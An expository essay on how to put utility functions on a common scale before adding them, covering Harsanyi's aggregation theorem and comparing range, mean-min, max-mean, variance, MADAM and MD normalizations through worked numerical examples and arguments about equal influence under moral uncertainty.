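# Variance Normalization, Equal Gains and Other Ways of Putting Utilities on a Common Scale

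## Why utilities need a common scale before they can be added

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the options a person prefers more get higher numbers. Utilitarians and many welfare economists want to add those numbers across people and choose the option with the highest total. Adding requires a common unit, which individual preferences do not supply. A person's choices can show how large her preference differences are relative to each other, but not relative to anyone else's. A normalization is a rule that sets the common unit by picking one utility function to represent each person, so that the sum has a definite value.

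Moral uncertainty raises the same problem as adding different people's utilities. A person may have some credence in several ethical theories, each of which scores her options in its own unit. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, treat the two problems as formally analogous and offer the same rules for both.

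### What preferences fix and what they leave open

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the modern way of measuring utility to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of a person's preferences. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea, and in 1944 he and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version, which measures utility through gambles.

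A man called Cal faces four options, A, B, C and D. He likes D most and C least, so we give D utility 1 and C utility 0. For each option in between, we find the gamble between D and C that he likes exactly as much. If he is indifferent between getting A for certain and a 45% chance of D (with C otherwise), A has utility 0.45. If he is indifferent between B and an even chance of D or C, B has utility 0.5.

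Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) show in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that the numbers constructed this way put the options in Cal's order of preference. They also show that the utility of any gamble equals its expected utility, which is found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. For example, a coin toss between A and B has utility 0.475, because swapping A and B for their equivalent gambles leaves Cal with a 47.5% chance of D. The construction assumes that Cal's preferences satisfy four axioms: he can compare any two gambles; his comparisons are transitive; mixing the same third gamble into two others does not change which of them he prefers; and no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

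The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. Suppose somebody else measures Cal's preferences on another scale, *v*, with different numbers for C and D. Cal is still indifferent between A and the 45% gamble, so

*v*(A) = 0.45 *v*(D) + 0.55 *v*(C) = [*v*(D) − *v*(C)] × 0.45 + *v*(C).

The same step works for every option, so the new scale is *au* + *b*, where *u* is the old scale, *a* is the distance between C and D on the new one, and *b* is the new number for C. Since Cal prefers D to C, *a* is positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The change preserves ratios of differences, so A lies 45% of the way from C to D on every admissible scale. Squaring Cal's numbers would preserve his order of preference but misdescribe which gambles he would accept. B would then have utility 0.25, but he would not trade B for a 25% chance of D.

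Utility functions of this kind are "unique up to *au* + *b*", and the freedom to choose *a* makes them hard to add. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the example of Alice, who prefers coffee to tea, and Bob, who prefers beer to vodka. If we have only their two utility functions, the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's is meaningless.

### The multiplier is a weight

Now suppose Cal shares the decision with two other people, Ann and Ben. Ann cares only about getting A. Ben is equally happy with B and C and equally unhappy with the other two options.

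| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cal | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Raw sum | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum with Ann's utilities doubled | 2.45 | 1.50 | 1 | 1 |

The raw sum is 0.05 higher for B than for A. Doubling Ann's numbers makes the sum higher for A, although the doubled function represents the same preferences as the original. Ann would make the same choices under either function, both among these options and among any gambles over them.

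In general, if each person *i* has the rescaled utility *aᵢuᵢ* + *bᵢ*, the total for an option *x* is

Σ *aᵢuᵢ*(*x*) + Σ *bᵢ*.

The second sum is the same for every option, so the constants have no effect on the choice. Adding 10 to all of Ben's numbers, for example, raises every total by 10 and still leaves B ahead of A by 0.05. The multipliers do affect the choice, because each one acts as a voting weight in the total. Choosing a unit for Ann's utilities therefore also sets how much she counts.

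In this example, the winner depends on the weights. If Ben's and Cal's utilities stay fixed, A overtakes B once Ann's are multiplied by more than 1.05. If Cal's are tripled instead, D wins with 3 against 2.5 for B. But the choice of scale can change the ranking of two options only when people disagree about them. No set of positive weights can put C on top, because Ann and Ben are indifferent between B and C, and Cal prefers B.

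The "raw" utilities in the table already reflect a choice among several normalizations. Each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, which gives everyone the same distance between their best and worst options.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He started from rankings of lotteries, one for each person and one for society. Suppose that all of these rankings satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the social ranking respects unanimity: a lottery at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Then the social ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights. The argument does not determine what those weights should be.

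Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof makes the source of the addition visible. Imagine two people, each of whom may or may not get a prize. On one coin toss, heads gives both of them their prizes and tails gives neither a prize. On another, heads gives a prize only to the first person and tails only to the second. Each person has an even chance of a prize either way, so by unanimity the two tosses are equally good. Write *V* for social utility and set the value of "neither" at 0. Taking expectations on both sides gives

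*V*(both) = *V*(first only) + *V*(second only).

The proof assumes that any combination of individual outcomes is possible, which the authors regard as harmless in ethical theory. But it does not determine how *V*(first only) compares with *V*(second only). If each person's own utility for a prize is 1, those two numbers are the weights. The premises hold for any positive weights, so both sums in the table for Ann, Ben and Cal satisfy them.

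Someone who already has a complete social ranking of lotteries can sometimes recover the weights from it. D'Aspremont and Mongin, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, name the condition that makes the weights unique, Independent Prospects. It requires that, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that person is not indifferent. The example meets this condition. Only Cal cares about the choice between B and C, only Ben cares about the choice between B and a coin toss over C and D, and only Ann cares about the choice between a 10/21 chance of A with B otherwise and a 10/21 chance of D with C otherwise. Yet the weights are unique only relative to the utility functions one started with, so halving Ann's utilities doubles her weight. One of Amartya Sen's main objections to the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism was that the weights cannot be determined independently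 of the functions they multiply. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts this point for expected utility but proves that outside that framework utilities and weights can often be identified separately.

Philosophers disagree about how the theorem bears on comparisons between people. John Broome held that the theorem presupposes such comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey held that it yields them. Jacob Nebel has argued that it does neither, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with him. On their view, the quantities in the sum are social utilities, which the weights tie to each person's private scale. This view seems right for anyone who has to make a decision. A planner who knew how to rank every lottery over A, B, C and D could work out Ann's weight from that ranking, but would then not need the sum.

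Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi had given no reason to think that utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense measures well-being. If utility were the square root of well-being, adding utilities would favour the worse off rather than maximize total well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no single precise quantitative meaning before decision theory offered one. She also separates the question of whether utility measures well-being, which concerns the shape of one person's scale, from the question of how to compare scales between people. Settling the first in Harsanyi's favour would still not determine Ann's multiplier.

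### Levels and differences

Comparisons of utility between people are either of levels, such as whether Ann is better off under A than Ben is under B, or of differences, such as whether Ann would gain more from a move from B to A than Ben would lose. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, illustrates the second kind with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. To decide which friend should have it, we ask who would enjoy the concert most, regardless of who is happiest to begin with.

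A utilitarian sum needs only comparisons of utility differences, while maximin, the rule that ranks options by how the worst-off person fares, needs comparisons of utility levels. In the example, if we add 10 to Ann's and Ben's utilities, Cal becomes the worst-off person under every option, so maximin selects his favourite, D. If we instead add 10 to Ben's and Cal's utilities, maximin selects A, Ann's favourite. The sum still favours B in both cases, because each change raises every option's total by 20.

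The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of utility differences from comparisons of utility levels by the rescalings that preserve them. If each person's utilities can be rescaled with a separate multiplier *aᵢ* and constant *bᵢ*, no comparison between people is meaningful. If everyone must share one multiplier but can have a separate constant, differences become comparable, which is all a normalization needs to achieve for utilities to be added. Comparing levels as well requires a shared constant.

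Without any comparability between people's utilities, the problem extends to methods other than utilitarianism. Sen proved in 1970 that when each person's utility scale can be changed independently and there are more than two options, no method of social ranking can satisfy the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. These conditions require a complete and transitive ranking for every possible set of utility functions, agreement with any unanimous strict preference, no dictator, and a ranking of any two options that depends only on people's utilities for those two. A common unit removes this obstacle if it comes from information other than the utility functions themselves. A normalization that computes the unit from those functions must still violate one of the conditions. Adding the normalized utilities violates the last one, because the ranking of A against B then depends on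 people's utilities for C and D as well.

### What a normalization is for

Two people can agree on a normalization and disagree about what they are doing with it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three aims.

A normalization may be a claim about how utilities really compare. Somebody who equalizes the distance from worst to best may believe that this distance really is the same for everyone. Such a claim can be true only if there is a fact about how utilities compare, and Harsanyi thought there was one. In his account, differences in taste come from differences in psychological make-up, so a single function gives the utility of any position to a person with any given characteristics. We know that function poorly and will often misjudge people unlike ourselves (he mentions admirers of a very esoteric form of abstract art), but our mistaken judgments are still meaningful. If he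 is right, a rule based only on the spread of someone's utilities is at best an estimate, and better psychological evidence could overturn it.

The aim of a common scale may instead be fairness, regardless of how people's utilities truly compare. The standard example is the "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that adding everyone's utilities at their true strength would let him dictate every outcome. One might accept that his preferences are that strong and still scale them down before adding.

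There may be no true comparison between utilities, in which case a normalization gives people a convention for reaching an equitable agreement. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest range voting as an example, since every voter scores the candidates between the same two limits.

The aim determines which objections count. Suppose reliable evidence showed that Ann's preference for A is twice as strong as the table says. Under the first aim, her numbers should double and A wins, but under the second, the evidence may be irrelevant and B can stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the opposite sort of objection to equating people at their best and worst options: it is not obviously fair to treat a modest person content with cheap food as being as well off as someone whom only caviar satisfies. This objection would still apply if the two were proven to be equally satisfied. Cotton-Barratt,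 MacAskill and Ord do not commit to any of the aims, and report that they disagree with one another about whether giving ethical theories equal influence has any bearing on how the theories truly compare.

### Three families of rule

Proposals for fixing the multipliers fall into three broad families. Equal-spread rules give everyone's utilities the same variance, range or other measure of spread over a set of options. Equal-gains rules come from bargaining theory and select an outcome at which everyone gains equally compared with what would happen without an agreement. Equal-marginal-value rules set units so that a little more of some standard good, such as money, adds the same amount to everyone's utility.

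Rules in the last family respond to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 complaint that people lack any "outside thing" against which to measure the units of two persons' utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, begin with the easiest case, in which each person's utility is the quantity of one good plus some function of everything else. For everyone, a utility difference of *t* then equals the value of *t* more units of that good. They then show that people's preferences may have several such common units, or none, and that when there are several, sums in different units generally rank the options differently.

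## Measures of spread that a normalization can equalize

Equal-spread rules divide each person's utilities by their spread, a measure of how far apart they lie over a set of options called the reference set. Everyone's utilities then have a spread of 1 over that set. The rules differ only in the statistic they use for spread.

The statistic we divide by must double when a person's utilities double and stay the same when we add a constant to them. Doubling Ann's utilities, which changed the winner from B to A in the earlier table, then has no effect, because her divisor doubles too.

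Here *u*(*x*) is a person's utility for option *x*, *n* is the number of options, and *m* is her mean utility over them. The six rules divide her utilities by the following amounts.

| Rule | Divisor | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Range | max *u* − min *u* | distance from worst option to best |
| Mean-min | *m* − min *u* | distance from worst option to the average |
| Max-mean | max *u* − *m* | distance from the average to the best option |
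| Variance | √[(1/*n*) Σ (*u*(*x*) − *m*)²] | standard deviation |
| MADAM | (1/*n*) Σ \|*u*(*x*) − median\| | mean absolute deviation from the median |
| MD | (1/*n*²) Σ Σ \|*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)\| | mean absolute difference between two options drawn at random |

Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Dividing by the variance would fail the test above, since doubling the utilities would quadruple the divisor. The formulas give every option the same weight. The general version replaces the plain averages with weighted ones, using weights assigned by a reference measure.

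### Where the rules came from

Economists call range normalization the zero-one rule, because everyone's worst option is usually set at 0 and their best at 1. In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the same rule for ethical theories, replacing utility with choice-worthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. Lockhart would treat each theory's best available option as equally right, and each theory's worst as equally wrong. He compared this to an election in which every qualified voter's ballot counts the same, however strongly the voters feel.

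In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) illustrate Lockhart's rule with two theories that a person finds equally likely. Options X, Y and Z score 10, 9 and 0 on the first theory and 0, 90 and 100 on the second. If we add the scores as they stand, Z wins with 100 to Y's 99. The rule shrinks the second theory's scores to 0, 9 and 10, so Y wins with 18, against 10 each for X and Z.

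In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman made a much stronger claim for the zero-one rule, though he was not recommending it. According to Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman argued that the rule is the only way to compare people's preferences, and that it is unfair. He held that a conception of well-being is untenable if it permits no ethically acceptable comparisons, and concluded that well-being cannot be the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub replied that Hausman's arguments for uniqueness fail, and that his last premise, if correct, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. The table above casts doubt on uniqueness because all six divisors use the same information about a person's preferences. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord cite their alternatives against Hausman for this reason.

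Mean-min and max-mean normalization entered the literature as objections to other rules. In 1970 Amartya Sen questioned whether the zero-one rule had any special claim to fairness, since other rules were just as symmetrical. His example was to give each person's worst option 0 and make her utilities for all the options sum to 1. When everyone faces the same number of options, this is mean-min normalization, because fixing the sum also fixes the average. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, raised four objections to Lockhart's rule. The last was that it is arbitrary to equalize the distance from worst to best rather than the distance from the mean to the best. Neither Sen nor Sepielli was recommending his alternative.

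In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong describes having long favoured max-mean as a way to act when uncertain which of several utility functions to maximize. A random choice among the options has the mean as its expected utility, so the divisor is what a person would gain if her favourite option replaced a random choice. Equalizing that gain gives each utility function the same chance to move the outcome away from a random choice and towards the options it ranks highly.

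Armstrong came to doubt the random starting point, partly because it includes options nobody would consider sensible. He instead starts from a "random dictator", a lottery that picks one person and gives her what she likes best. For Ann, Ben and Cal, the lottery picks A, D and one of Ben's two favourites with equal probability. B then has the highest total, however we break the tie between Ben's favourites.

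This divisor depends on what everybody else wants, not just on one person's utilities. Armstrong noticed that it may count agreement twice. Suppose nine people want one thing and a tenth wants another, and each values their favourite at 1 and the alternative at 0. The lottery gives each of the nine an expected utility of 0.9, so their divisor is 0.1, while the tenth person's is 0.9. Dividing by these numbers makes the majority outweigh the tenth person by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Armstrong was unsure how serious a problem this is.

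Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord introduced variance, MADAM and MD as normalizations of ethical theories, and picked these three because each follows from a natural set of axioms.

### People who are indifferent

If a person is indifferent between all the options, all six divisors are zero. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord leave her utilities as they are. Lockhart's version treats all the options as maximally right. Both conventions add the same amount to every option's total, so the choice between them doesn't affect how the options rank.

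Even the slightest preference, however, gives a person full weight. Suppose Dee joins Ann, Ben and Cal. She prefers C and is indifferent among the other three options. C could not win before, whatever the weights, but with Dee it wins under all six rules.

Dee's utility function cannot show that she hardly cares, any more than Ann's could. Someone who knows Dee might say this about her, but we would need evidence from outside the reference set to give her less weight.

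### Ann, Ben and Cal under the six rules

Ann's utilities for A, B, C and D are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, so the squared deviations are 0.5625 for A and 0.0625 for each of the others. These average 0.1875, and the square root, which is the standard deviation, is 0.433. The same steps give 0.5 for Ben and 0.354 for Cal. After variance normalization, A is worth 1/0.433 = 2.31 to Ann, 0 to Ben and 0.45/0.354 = 1.27 to Cal, for a total of 3.58.

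| Rule | Ann's divisor | Ben's divisor | Cal's divisor | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | B |
| Mean-min | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.488 | 4.92 | 3.03 | 2.00 | 2.05 | A |
| Max-mean | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.513 | 2.21 | 2.98 | 2.00 | 1.95 | B |
| Variance | 0.433 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 3.58 | 3.41 | 2.00 | 2.82 | A |
| MADAM | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.263 | 5.71 | 3.90 | 2.00 | 3.81 | A |
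| MD | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.381 | 3.85 | 3.31 | 2.00 | 2.62 | A |

Only comparisons within a row mean anything, since each rule has its own unit.

The choice between A and B depends mostly on Ann and Ben, because Cal is nearly indifferent between the two options. Ann likes one of the four options and Ben likes two. Under range normalization this difference doesn't affect their weights, so their preferences cancel out and Cal's slight preference for B decides. Max-mean gives Ben more weight than Ann. A random choice would already give him an even chance of satisfaction, so he has less to gain than Ann from getting his way, and his divisor is smaller. The other four rules give Ann the smaller divisor. Her weight is 1.15 times Ben's under variance, 1.33 times under MD, and twice his under MADAM and mean-min.

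### Borda scores

The Borda rule, a voting method that uses only rankings, gives each option one point for every option ranked below it and adds up the points. Over *n* options in a strict order, every voter hands out the scores 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n* − 1. Their mean is (*n* − 1)/2 and the mean of their squares is (*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/6, so the variance is

(*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/6 − (*n* − 1)²/4 = (*n*² − 1)/12.

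If nobody ranks two options equally, every voter assigns the same list of Borda scores, though the order may differ. The variance is therefore the same for every voter (1.25 with four options), and the scores need neither variance normalization nor any of the other five normalizations.

Ties can change the variance. To handle them, *Moral Uncertainty* scores each option by subtracting the number of options ranked above it from the number ranked below it. This makes the steps between ranks twice as large, so the variance for a strict ranking is (*n*² − 1)/3, or 5 with four options. Cal's scores have a variance of 5, but Ben's have 4 and Ann's have 3, because Ben and Ann rank some options equally. B wins on the raw scores, with 2 points against 0 for A and D, and it still wins if we equalize the three variances.

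Borda scores achieve this uniformity by discarding information. The two theories that scored X, Y and Z in Lockhart's example rank the options in opposite orders, so the Borda rule produces a three-way tie, even though Y falls short of each theory's best option by at most a tenth of the gap between its best and worst. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, raises the related objection that the rule seems to treat a mere ranking as if it contained distances. Where some theories supply only rankings, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord still tentatively suggest using Borda scores for those theories, scaled to have the same variance as the choice-worthiness of the others. They do not claim that the scaled scores represent choice-worthiness.

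### Mirror-image preferences

Sen and Sepielli both suggested that any choice among the rules would be arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that we can test the rules by whether they give equal influence over a person's decisions to theories in which she has equal credence. They call this standard the principle of equal say. They begin with cases in which it seems clear what equal influence requires.

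A top-heavy function puts most options near the top and a few far below, as when a theory counts most outcomes as about equally good but a few as catastrophic. A bottom-heavy function is a top-heavy one turned upside down, so equal influence seems to require that the two have the same spread after normalization.

Suppose two people face ten options. Both are indifferent between the first nine, but one dreads the tenth and the other longs for it. Their preferences have the same structure, so we would expect them to cancel out. Under max-mean, the person who dreads the option has a divisor of 0.1 and the person who longs for it has a divisor of 0.9, so dread counts for nine times as much as longing. Under mean-min, longing counts for nine times as much as dread. The other four rules give the two people equal divisors.

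Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that the bias might be acceptable if there were a reason to treat rare disasters differently from rare triumphs, but they see none. Someone who thinks avoiding disaster should come first could favor max-mean for that reason. But that is a substantive ethical view, and a procedure meant to be neutral between ethical views should not build it in.

### Clusters and outliers

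The case against range normalization involves comparing two other shapes of function. A bipolar function sorts nearly all options into two clusters, with little difference within each. An example is a theory on which violating rights is forbidden, everything else is permitted, and no violation is much worse than another. An outlier function puts most options close together in the middle, with a few extremely good and a few extremely bad. An example is a form of utilitarianism with a very high maximum and a very low minimum.

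The next table again uses ten options. The top-heavy and bottom-heavy functions are those of the two people above. The bipolar function assigns 1 to five options and 0 to the other five. The outlier function assigns 1 to one option, 0.5 to eight and 0 to one. Each entry is the distance from the best option to the worst after normalization.

| Function | Range | Mean-min | Max-mean | Variance | MADAM | MD |
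|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-heavy | 1 | 1.11 | 10 | 3.33 | 10 | 5.56 |
| Bottom-heavy | 1 | 10 | 1.11 | 3.33 | 10 | 5.56 |
| Bipolar | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outlier | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.47 | 10 | 5.56 |

Under range normalization the bipolar and outlier functions both span a distance of 1, but the bipolar function has much more influence over ordinary decisions. Two options picked at random will often be a full unit apart on the bipolar function, but will usually be at the same level on the outlier function. Max-mean and mean-min have the same fault here, because the mean of a symmetrical function lies halfway between its best and worst options. Variance, MADAM and MD stretch the outlier function relative to the bipolar one.

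Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord illustrate the problem with the example of Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. Range normalization treats a lie on the absolutist theory as being as bad as going from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one.

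Suppose the lie would save four people, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. The utilitarian scale then spans twenty billion lives, and the lie moves Sophie up it by one five-billionth of its length. She must tell the truth unless her credence in the absolute ban falls below about one in five billion. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this kind of result incredible and reject range normalization because of it.

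The objection applies to broad normalization, which fixes one scale across all the decisions Sophie might face. Lockhart's rule, as he stated it, is narrow and rescales the theories separately within each decision. If Sophie's only options at the door are to lie or not to lie, both theories have a range of 1 in that decision, so the theory with 99% credence determines the choice and the rule recommends lying.

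It is also less clear than the diagrams suggest that variance normalization gives Sophie the answer that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord want. If the absolutist theory forbids half the options in the reference set, its standard deviation is half the distance between forbidden and permitted. Sophie should then lie only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores is below about 198 lives. Suppose that ordinary options lie close to the middle of the utilitarian scale and the rest lie at its two ends. Because variance squares each deviation, the extreme options must make up less than about four in ten quadrillion of the reference set for lying to be right. MADAM and MD do not square deviations, so this share can be far larger, up to roughly one in fifty million for MADAM and one in a hundred million for MD. The result under variance normalization therefore depends heavily on how much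 weight the reference measure gives to extreme options.

A defender of range normalization could also question the verdict. Perhaps the absolutist theory does hold that lying is worse than almost anything, and a scale on which ignoring the theory matters little misrepresents it. The Sophie case is therefore a stronger objection to range normalization as a fair procedure or a convention than as a description of how the theories truly compare.

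A more basic difficulty is that some theories have no best or worst option. A theory that counts every additional happy life as an improvement, for example, has no best possible outcome, so its range is not finite. Sepielli raised this objection against Lockhart, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note that it affects max-mean and mean-min in much the same way. An unbounded function can still have a finite variance if the reference measure gives extreme options little enough weight.

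### Choosing among variance, MADAM and MD

Variance, MADAM and MD pass both tests because they treat mirror images alike and shrink bipolar functions relative to outlier ones, though by different amounts. In the ten-option table, the outlier function has 2.2 times the range of the bipolar one under variance, 2.8 times under MD and 5 times under MADAM. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find no clear intuition about which ratio is right.

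The disagreement can change decisions. All three rules choose A for Ann, Ben and Cal, but if Cal's utility for A were 0.35 instead of 0.45, variance normalization would choose B, while MADAM and MD would still choose A. If Cal's utility for A fell to 0.1, MD would switch to B as well. MADAM would still choose A, because it gives Ann twice Ben's weight and Cal's preference is not strong enough to make up the difference. Few people will have a firm view about which of these switches is correct.

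The three rules depend on different features of a person's utilities. With an even number of options, MADAM depends only on how much more total utility the upper half has than the lower half, so moving utility between options within the upper half leaves it unchanged. Variance is sensitive to such a move, and it gives large deviations more than proportional weight. MD counts the distance between every pair of options in proportion to its size. To prefer one of these rules, we need an account of what influence over a decision is, which examples of this kind do not supply.

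## Arguments that equal variance gives equal influence

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord choose among variance, MADAM and MD by defining influence in two ways and working out which rule equalizes it under each definition. The first definition measures a person's influence by how far her utilities are from complete indifference, and the second by how much a little extra weight for her would affect decisions. Variance normalization is the only rule that both definitions support, but each definition also supports a rival if one premise changes.

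### Influence as distance from indifference

A uniform utility function gives every option the same number, so a person with one has no influence on the choice. A person whose numbers are nearly equal has almost no influence, as Ann would if we multiplied all of hers by 0.001. If everyone starts with a uniform function and the same amount of credit, and each move away from uniformity uses up credit in proportion to its length, then equal influence means that everyone's function ends up equally far from the nearest uniform one.

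To measure this distance, we treat a utility function over *n* options as a point in *n*-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each option. With two options, the uniform functions form the diagonal line on which both coordinates are equal. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord plot three theories that score a pair of options at (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1). Their perpendicular distances from the diagonal are 3.54, 0.71 and 2.12. Multiplying the second theory's scores by 5 and the third's by 1.67 would make their distances equal to the first's.

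The general result follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Let *m* be the mean of a person's utilities, and subtract it from each of them. The remainders sum to zero, which makes them perpendicular to the line of uniform functions, because that line runs in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The nearest uniform function therefore has the value *m* everywhere, and the distance to it is

√[Σ (*u*(*x*) − *m*)²] = √*n* × standard deviation.

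The published proof omits the factor √*n* and equates the distance with the standard deviation. This makes no difference when everyone faces the same *n* options, but it can matter for broad normalization, which averages over option sets of different sizes. If we average squared distances, a set of nine options counts three times as much as a set of three with the same variance.

The paper motivates the idea of credit with the claim that a theory has more influence if it moves two options away from the rest than if it moves only one. The claim holds for four options, where (1, 1, 0, 0) is at distance 1 and (1, 0, 0, 0) is at distance 0.87. But with three options the two distances are equal, and with two options, moving both by the same amount leaves the function uniform.

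### Which distance to use

So far we have used Euclidean distance. We could instead add up the absolute differences between the two functions, or take only the largest difference.

Suppose we measure the distance between a person's utilities and a uniform value *a* by adding up the absolute differences. Raising *a* slightly brings it closer to every option above it and further from every option below it, so the sum is smallest at the median, where equally many options lie on each side. The minimum is *n* times the mean absolute deviation from the median, so making this distance equal for everyone gives MADAM. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference, the best *a* lies halfway between the best and worst options, and the distance is half the range. Making that distance equal for everyone gives range normalization.

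| Distance | Nearest uniform value | Rule | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | median | MADAM | 1 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Euclidean | mean | variance | 0.87 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest difference | midpoint | range | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three belong to an infinite family of distances. For any exponent *k* of at least 1, we can raise the absolute differences to the power *k*, add them and take the *k*th root. The sum of absolute differences has exponent 1, Euclidean distance has exponent 2, and the largest difference is the limit as *k* grows. For Ann, Ben and Cal, A wins when *k* is 1, 2 or 3, and B wins when *k* is 4 or more. The idea of credit excludes max-mean and mean-min, because every distance in the family treats a function and its mirror image alike, but the idea does not determine which exponent to use.

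Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct" here, but point out in its favour that it is the only distance in the family that is isotropic, meaning that it treats all directions in the space equally. Suppose one person puts one option 0.71 above the middle, another 0.71 below it, and the other two in the middle. A second person puts two options 0.5 above and two 0.5 below. Under Euclidean distance, the two people are equally far from indifference. Under the sum of absolute differences, the second person is further away (2 against 1.41), and under the largest difference, the first is further away (0.71 against 0.5). It is hard to see why influence should follow the Euclidean answer. Renaming the options should not affect anyone's influence, but all the distances in the family satisfy that requirement.

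A theorem about the geometry of preferences gives a less aesthetic reason for using Euclidean distance. In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) treat all utility functions that represent the same preferences as a single point. Once they remove the point for complete indifference, the remaining points form a sphere. They impose two conditions on how distance is measured on this sphere. Relabelling the options must leave distances unchanged, and shortest paths must preserve agreement. If Alice's preferences move along a shortest path to Betty's, for example, her ranking of any two lotteries that they ranked the same way at the start must not change along the way.

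A Riemannian metric is a smooth way of measuring length that obeys Pythagoras's theorem over very small distances. When there are at least four options, the round metric is the only Riemannian metric that meets both conditions, apart from the choice of unit. It measures the angle between two people's utilities after subtracting each person's mean.

To calculate these angles, Durand and colleagues represent each preference by utilities whose mean is 0 and whose squares sum to 1. Apart from the choice of unit, these are variance-normalized utilities. However, they warn that the theorem "conveys no message for interpersonal comparison of utilities". They discard the length of each utility function before they define the metric, so the metric can measure how far two people disagree but not how far either is from indifference. The theorem also considers only Riemannian metrics, which already share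 much of what distinguishes Euclidean distance from its rivals. It helps somebody who has already decided to measure both disagreement and influence with one inner product (the operation that defines angles and lengths in Euclidean geometry), but it does not show that influence is a length of this kind.

*What's So Special About Euclidean Distance?* (D'Agostino 2007) is more cautious about the choice. It identifies properties that single out versions of Euclidean distance from a wide class of measures, and proposes checking whether a given application calls for those properties. Its own applications are social mobility and spatial models of voting. A similar check for influence would need an independent account of what influence is, such as the one in the next argument.

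### Influence as the power to change a decision

In voting theory, a voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the outcome, if every combination of the others' votes is equally likely. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord adapt this to theories held with different credences. If every credence were a multiple of 1%, we could picture an electorate of 100 voters, each voting for one theory. Finer credences need larger electorates, so they take the limit and ask what the first tiny amount of credence in a theory achieves.

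Let *S* be the combined score of each option before we add a new person, and treat *S* as uncertain. We give the new person, whose normalized utilities are *u*, a small share *p* of the weight, so the new score is (1 − *p*)*S* + *pu*. Suppose she prefers *x* to *y* by *t* = *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*). Her share changes the ranking of the two options only if *y* was ahead by less than *pt*/(1 − *p*). For small *p*, the probability of this is about *hpt*, where *h* is the probability density of *y*'s lead over *x* at zero and so measures how likely a near tie is.

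The derivative at *p* = 0 is *ht*, so her chance of changing a decision between two options is proportional to the distance between them on her scale. With more options, she could also break a near-tie among three or more, but the probability of that shrinks with *p*² and so doesn't affect the derivative. If every pair is equally likely to be in close contention for first place, her total power is proportional to the mean absolute difference between two options, and equalizing total power gives MD.

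This measure counts every changed decision equally. By a person's own lights, getting her way over a pinprick matters much less than getting her way over a million deaths. We can therefore multiply the chance of changing each decision by the resulting gain, which is also *t*. The derivative becomes *ht*², and averaging over pairs gives the mean squared difference. For any utility function,

mean of (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))² over all pairs = 2 × variance,

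so equalizing expected gains gives variance normalization.

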